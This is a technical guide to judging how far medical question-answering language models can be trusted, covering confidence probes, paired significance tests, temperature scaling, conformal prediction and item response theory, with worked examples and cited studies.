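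A correctness probe would face this problem whenever the questions got harder. Suppose it is trained on exam questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and then used on expert-level questions, of which the model gets only 30% right. Even if right and wrong answers each produce the same hidden states as before, the probe's probabilities will be far too high, because the odds of a right answer have fallen by a factor of 21, from 9:1 to 3:7. If the probe gives an answer a 97% chance of being right, the odds are about 32:1, and dividing them by 21 gives a true probability of about 61%. The evaluator could correct this by marking a sample of expert-level answers and lowering the constant b.

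That correction would not help if the hidden states differed on expert-level questions. To check, the evaluator could train one probe on MedQA and another on part of MedXpertQA, then test both on the remaining MedXpertQA questions. If only the second probe worked, a hospital would need graded answers to expert-level questions to train its own. If neither predicted errors better than the probability of the answer letter or a classifier given only the words, there would be little reason to use a probe.

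This test would be fairer with a stronger open-weight model than MedGemma 27B. MedGemma 27B scores so low on MedXpertQA that many of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no probe could predict.

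## Combining the measures into a verdict

After these steps, an evaluator may have several scores for each answer, such as stated confidence, the probability of the chosen letter, agreement among repeated answers and a probe's estimate. The evaluator still has to decide which scores to keep, which model to use, and which answers staff may accept without asking a specialist.

### Does an internal measure add anything?

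An internal-processing measure can predict errors and still be useless, because the model's output may already carry the same information. To find out, the evaluator fits two logistic regressions to answers marked right or wrong:

baseline: log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × confidence

extended: log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × measure

The gain is the extended regression's AUROC minus the baseline's, on questions not used to fit either regression. The evaluator should calculate it on new questions from the same set, on specialties left out of the fitting, and on a different question set, for example by fitting on MedQA and testing on MedXpertQA.

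A weak baseline can make a measure look more useful than it is. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on a small model and synthetic logic puzzles. On a fresh set of 599 puzzles, adding hidden states to a baseline of response length and token confidence raised AUROC by 0.095. When the baseline also included prompt length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.032 (95% confidence interval −0.031 to 0.098). In a related test early in the reasoning, hidden states added no measurable improvement to a baseline that included agreement among several finished answers. A medical baseline should therefore include response length, agreement among repeated answers, and simple facts about the question, such as its specialty and length.

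The closest medical evidence comes from Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters MedQA questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer, and trained probes to tell whether the answer was right. AUROC fell by only about 0.03 on specialties left out of training, but by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. Testing only on new specialties would have made the probes look much more reliable than they were.

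The probes beat token entropy and agreement among samples by 0.06 to 0.11, but only matched a simpler signal, the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Combining the probe with that signal may still help if the two fail on different questions. The models were judging answers supplied to them, and their own mistakes may be harder to detect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar tie for Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.59 for hidden states just before the answer and 0.62 for calibrated confidence.

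#### How large a gain is worth having

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a hospital uses its 500 most confident answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the number of errors depends on AUROC like this:

| AUROC | Wrong answers among the 500 | Extra questions a specialist would have to take for the same result at an AUROC of 0.75 |
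|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 68 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 59 | 64 |

A gain of 0.02 saves a specialist about 25 questions in 1,000, which would rarely justify running an open-weight model and recording its hidden states. A gain of 0.05 saves about 64 and may well be worth it, especially where errors are dangerous. A reasonable requirement is a gain of about 0.05 on a question set not used for fitting, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

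Confirming small gains also takes many puzzles. Kirin's interval of about ±0.065 came from 599 puzzles with several answers each. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take roughly ten times as many puzzles.

### Two models on 400 expert questions

The following example is invented. Two models answer the same 400 expert-level questions, and the evaluator ranks each model's answers by confidence.

| Right answers | Model A | Model B |
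|---|---|---|
| All 400 questions | 280 (70%) | 264 (66%) |
| The model's 200 most confident answers | 150 (75%) | 170 (85%) |
| Its other 200 answers | 130 (65%) | 94 (47%) |

If staff use every answer, model A is better, with 120 errors against model B's 136. If staff use only the half of the answers each model is most confident in and specialists take the rest, model B is better, with 30 errors against 50. Model A is slightly more accurate overall, but its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. Both qualities matter when staff select answers by confidence, so an evaluator has to know how staff will use a model before choosing one.

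Neither model would suit a hospital that tolerates at most 5% errors. The evaluator could raise the threshold, which would send more questions to specialists, but these figures don't show whether model B's 100 most confident answers would meet that limit.

The Wilson interval shows how much each accuracy could vary by chance:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For all 400 questions, the formula gives intervals of 65.3% to 74.3% for model A and 61.2% to 70.5% for model B. For the confident halves, it gives 68.6% to 80.5% for model A and 79.4% to 89.3% for model B. Both pairs of intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that two models are equally good.

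#### The paired test

Both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can set aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose that, among the rest, model A was right on 56 and model B on 40. In the exact McNemar test, p is the probability that 96 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. Here p is about 0.13, so A's lead could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points.

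The same two scores could support a firmer conclusion. If A alone had been right on 28 questions and B alone on 12, the lead would still be 16 questions, but p would be about 0.02. Readers can't calculate p from published accuracies alone, which is a good reason for evaluators to release each model's result on every question.

For selective answering, the evaluator can count the questions on which staff would have accepted a wrong answer. Suppose they would have accepted wrong answers from both models on 12 questions, from only model A on 38 and from only model B on 18. These counts match the example's 50 errors for A and 30 for B, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.01. Model B's 10-point lead among accepted answers has an interval of about 3 to 17 points. The evidence for this lead is much stronger than the evidence for model A's lead on the full set.

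That calculation treats the two groups of 200 as fixed, although a different sample of questions would have moved the cut-off. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, then ranking the answers again and recalculating the difference. It repeats all these steps a few thousand times. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) is a useful example of how to report comparisons of overall accuracy. It combines Wilson intervals, exact McNemar tests and 2,000 bootstrap resamples that keep both models' outputs for a question together.

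#### Sample size

In *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026), one set-up of the Jev decision model got 108 of 120 questions right and another got 112. From the first set-up to the second, five answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong, which gives p = 0.219. The same pattern on twice as many questions, with ten answers improving and two getting worse, would have given p = 0.04.

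In the invented example, one model is right and the other wrong on 24% of the questions. The evaluator would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference between them. A set of 400 can reveal large differences but can't reliably separate models a few points apart.

### Real results from selective answering

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, a model adapted for Arabic. The test used 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. Mariya ranked the answers by the gap between the model's two most probable options.

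| Error rate (%) when the model answers | All questions | Top 80% | Top 60% | Top 40% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 44.3 | 35.4 |
| Jais, English | 63.1 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 54.3 |

A hospital could bring Qwen's error rate in English below 10% by discarding four answers in five. Jais's error rate stays well above 10% in every row, however many answers the hospital discards. The two question sets differ in subject and level, so the table doesn't show that Arabic itself makes confidence less reliable. Both models are also small and weak by current standards.

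An observed error rate is only an estimate, and a hospital may want an upper limit on the true rate. Model B's confident half contained 30 errors in 200 answers. If its true error rate were 20%, it would make 30 or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 20%. To support a limit of 15% with the same confidence, the 200 answers could contain at most 21 errors. If the evaluator tries several thresholds and picks the best, each one has to pass a stricter test, because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

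*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used this approach on a system that samples eight answers and looks up documents when they disagree. On MedQA, the eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, but were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). Agreement can't reveal these errors, so the researchers also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the answer held up against documents chosen to contradict it.

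With an error limit of 15%, the rule accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those accepted were wrong. The limit was easy to meet, since accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%. Per 100 unanimous answers, the rule accepted about five wrong answers, compared with about seven if the same number had been dropped at random. The improvement is real but modest for a method that needs an extra search and eight more answers per question.

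### Temperature scaling

Selective answering needs only the ranking of the answers. A doctor who reads "90%" also needs the number to be right. Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities with a single number, T:

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pₖ is the original probability of option k, and the sum runs over all the options. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. With T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 65%, 17%, 12% and 7% after rounding. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the right options most probable on a set of questions with known answers.

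The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. AUROC usually changes little, though the ranking of questions by confidence can shift because each new confidence value also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options.

Mariya's models needed large corrections. Qwen gave its answer more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions, but was right on only 66% of those. The best T was 8.7. If the other three options are equally likely, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 39% and one of 99.99% to 52%, so the correction also spreads out values that would all have rounded to 100%. Across both models and languages, the correction removed 82% to 93% of the ECE.

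The low ECE for Jais in Arabic is misleading. Scaling reduced it to 0.042, but 98% of the scaled confidences were near 27% or 33%, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The model was right 31% of the time, so most of its scaled confidences were close to its average accuracy and did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction

A model can also return several options instead of one answer with a percentage. Conformal prediction builds a set of options meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The evaluator starts with m calibration questions and records how little probability the model gave each right option:

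s = 1 − p(right option)

For 90% coverage, the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold q is the score at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration questions, that is the 90th score. On a new question, the set contains every option whose score, 1 − p, is at most q. If q is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. The scaled probabilities of 65%, 17%, 12% and 7% would then give a doctor a set of two diagnoses to consider.

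The method works with any model, however badly calibrated, but a poor model gives larger sets. The coverage guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. If one question in five was hard, and the sets contained the right option for every easy question but only half of the hard ones, overall coverage would still be 90%.

#### Two medical studies

Testoni and Calixto applied the method to three 70-billion-parameter models on six common specialties. They asked each question 20 times and used the share of answers that chose an option as its probability. Llama-3.1-70B's threshold was 0.65, so an option had to appear in at least seven of the 20 answers. Mariya used the option probabilities directly, after temperature scaling. Both aimed for 90%.

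| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Average options in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.7 | 85.5 | 1.08 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.9 | 90.1 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 89.7 | 93.8 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 56.1 | 90.5 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 43.0 | 90.1 | 3.26 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 36.9 | 90.2 | 3.44 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 30.8 | 90.0 | 3.68 |

*For the first three models, accuracy is that of the most common of the 20 answers.*

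Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in every specialty and question type. Its overall shortfall is too large to be chance, given 320 calibration questions per specialty and about 870 test questions. The calibration questions came from the validation part of the dataset and the test questions from other parts, so the two groups were probably less alike than they looked. The shortfalls in single specialties are less certain. OpenBioLLM's coverage in infectious diseases was 86%, four points below the target, but with only about 145 questions that gap could be chance.

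Mariya split each question set at random, so the calibration and test questions were alike. With this split, coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and scaling. But the prediction sets were often useless. Two-thirds of Jais's Arabic sets contained every option, and on average they held 89% of the options, while a random selection would need 90% to reach the same coverage.

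The average also hid lower coverage on some groups of questions. When Qwen returned a single option, it was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, both below the 90% that a doctor might assume. Coverage on Arabic surgery questions was also 78%. A hospital should therefore check coverage separately for each specialty and for sets with only one option, which staff are most likely to act on.

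### Why the guarantee fails on unfamiliar questions

The 90% guarantee holds if the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that nobody could tell if the two sets had been shuffled together. Exam questions and unfamiliar expert-level questions aren't exchangeable.

Suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at 15% because the right option gets at least that much probability on 90% of exam questions. On expert-level questions, the right option might reach 15% only 55% of the time. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right option, would then fall from 90% to 55%, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the output alone. The sets may even stay small, because an overconfident model gives nearly all of its probability to one wrong option.

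A certified error limit depends on the same condition. *Unanimously Wrong* found that 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 79.0% on expert-level questions, where the system's accuracy was close to chance. Jev's 90% threshold likewise let through far more errors on difficult diagnoses than on licensing questions.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two settings on eight small models: the precision of the weights, which developers reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which makes output probabilities more or less extreme. On MMLU-Pro, with a target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when the calibration and test settings matched and 63.9% when they didn't. The lowest figure was 50.8%.

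Those figures are for one low-temperature test setting, and other combinations did less harm or gave coverage above the target. Still, a hospital that sets its threshold on a full-precision model and then installs a compressed version should set the threshold again. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest using the largest threshold from all the settings that might apply. This restores the guarantee for those settings, but it gives larger sets and doesn't help with new kinds of question.

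Better scores can reduce the problem. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the question reduced a model's uncertainty about its answer at each layer, and combined this with how often the answer appeared. They set thresholds on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another. Compared with a method based on outputs alone, the share of answer sets that missed the right answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the average set shrank from 2.17 options to 1.80. On MedMCQA, where calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, the share fell by only 0.6 points for both models tested. This is some evidence that internal measures help most when the test questions differ from the calibration questions, but the researchers say their method doesn't restore the guarantee.

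The dependable remedy is to calibrate on questions like those the model will face. A hospital could have specialists write and answer several hundred, then use half to set the threshold and half to check it. It would repeat this whenever the model, its settings or the type of question changes. This can't cover kinds of questions that nobody thought to include, so staff still need a way to refer questions that look unusual.

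### Comparing models across sets of different difficulty

Evaluators often have scores for one model on an easy set and for another on a hard one. Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, puts both on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the same function as in a probe, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1.5 for every question. A model that gets 82% on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1. A model that gets 50% on questions of difficulty 2 has an ability of 2, so it is the stronger one despite its lower score. The first model would get about 18% on the harder questions.

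To put the difficulties on one scale, some models or doctors must have answered questions from both sets. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, gave 80 models the same 1,100 questions, drawn from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA and spread evenly over 11 topics. GPT-5 came first with 74.4%. The top five models ranked the same by ability as by accuracy, and lower down most models moved by a place or two. The theory therefore changes the ranking little when every model answers every question, and is more useful when models have answered different ones.

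It also helps to find faulty questions. Luo and colleagues found 15 on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones (a negative a). One of them, about rapid prototyping, had "All of the above" as its answer, but some of the other options were too vague to be called true.

Claude 3 Opus ranked 23rd overall but first in communication. With 100 questions per topic, the margin of error for an ability is typically about half a unit, so its lead in communication may be due to chance. The formula also doesn't account for guessing, which raises scores more on four-option questions than on ten-option ones. Studies that mix the two should add a minimum chance of success for each question to the formula.

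An evaluator could also use the theory to check whether a model does worse than expected on unfamiliar questions. Suppose the evaluator estimates the difficulty of a new set from doctors' answers, and the model's results on public questions predict that it will get 62% of the new ones right. If it gets 50% on several hundred questions, difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortfall. The model may have memorised some of the public questions, or the new ones may require knowledge it lacks. The formula represents ability as a single number for each topic, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

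### A shorter procedure for closed models

With a closed model, the evaluator can use only what Lin and colleagues call black-box signals, such as stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, plus token probabilities if the provider supplies them. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Record the exact model identifier, the date, the prompt and the reasoning setting.
2. Ask each question once and collect a confidence, using the letter's probability if the model answers directly and the provider supplies it, and stated confidence otherwise.
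3. Ask nine more times with the options reordered, and record how many answers agree.
4. Ask a model from another developer, and record whether it gives the same answer.
5. Combine these signals in a regression on half of the questions, choose a threshold there, and count the errors among accepted answers on the other half.
6. Keep a private set of about 200 questions and run it again every month and after every update.

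The last step also catches unannounced model updates. Suppose 16 answers go from right to wrong between one month and the next, and five go from wrong to right. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03, so the hospital should stop using the old threshold until it has repeated the fifth step.

For free-text answers, the evaluator can replace the agreement count with semantic entropy and mark each answer against a yes-or-no outcome chosen in advance. Conformal prediction also works on closed models, because the evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of responses that give each answer in place of probabilities, as Testoni and Calixto did.

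### From results to a verdict

A model can show several of these patterns. The evaluator should start at the top of the table, because problems there make the later results hard to interpret.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much lower on new questions than on public ones of equal difficulty | The public scores are inflated | Use only the new questions from here on |
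| Accuracy on expert-level questions is close to guessing | The model can't do the task | Try another model, or supply guidelines and test again |
| The interval for the difference between two models includes zero | The test can't separate them | Add questions, or choose by cost and ease of use |
| One model is more accurate overall, and the other makes fewer errors among its confident answers | The choice depends on how staff will use the answers | Choose the second if specialists take the remaining questions, and the first if staff use every answer |
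| AUROC is good but ECE is high | The ranking is useful and the percentages are wrong | Apply temperature scaling on local questions, then check ECE on others |
| ECE is low but AUROC is near 0.5 | Confidence reports only the average accuracy | Don't use a confidence threshold; try repeated answers or a second model |
| Repeated answers agree, but many unanimous answers are wrong | The model makes stable mistakes | Compare with another developer's model and have specialists check a sample |
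| A threshold works on exam questions and fails on expert-level ones | The threshold doesn't transfer | Set it again on expert-level questions from the intended specialty |
| Conformal sets reach their target but contain most of the options | The coverage is real and the sets are uninformative | Send these questions to a specialist |
| An internal measure helps only on the set used for fitting | It has learned features of that set | Leave it out |
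| An internal measure adds about 0.05 or more to AUROC on other sets, and the interval excludes zero | It is worth using with that model | Add it to the regression, and repeat the test after any change to the model |
| Accepted answers meet the error limit on new local questions in each specialty | Staff can use the accepted answers in those specialties | Start with specialists checking a sample, and rerun the private questions every month |
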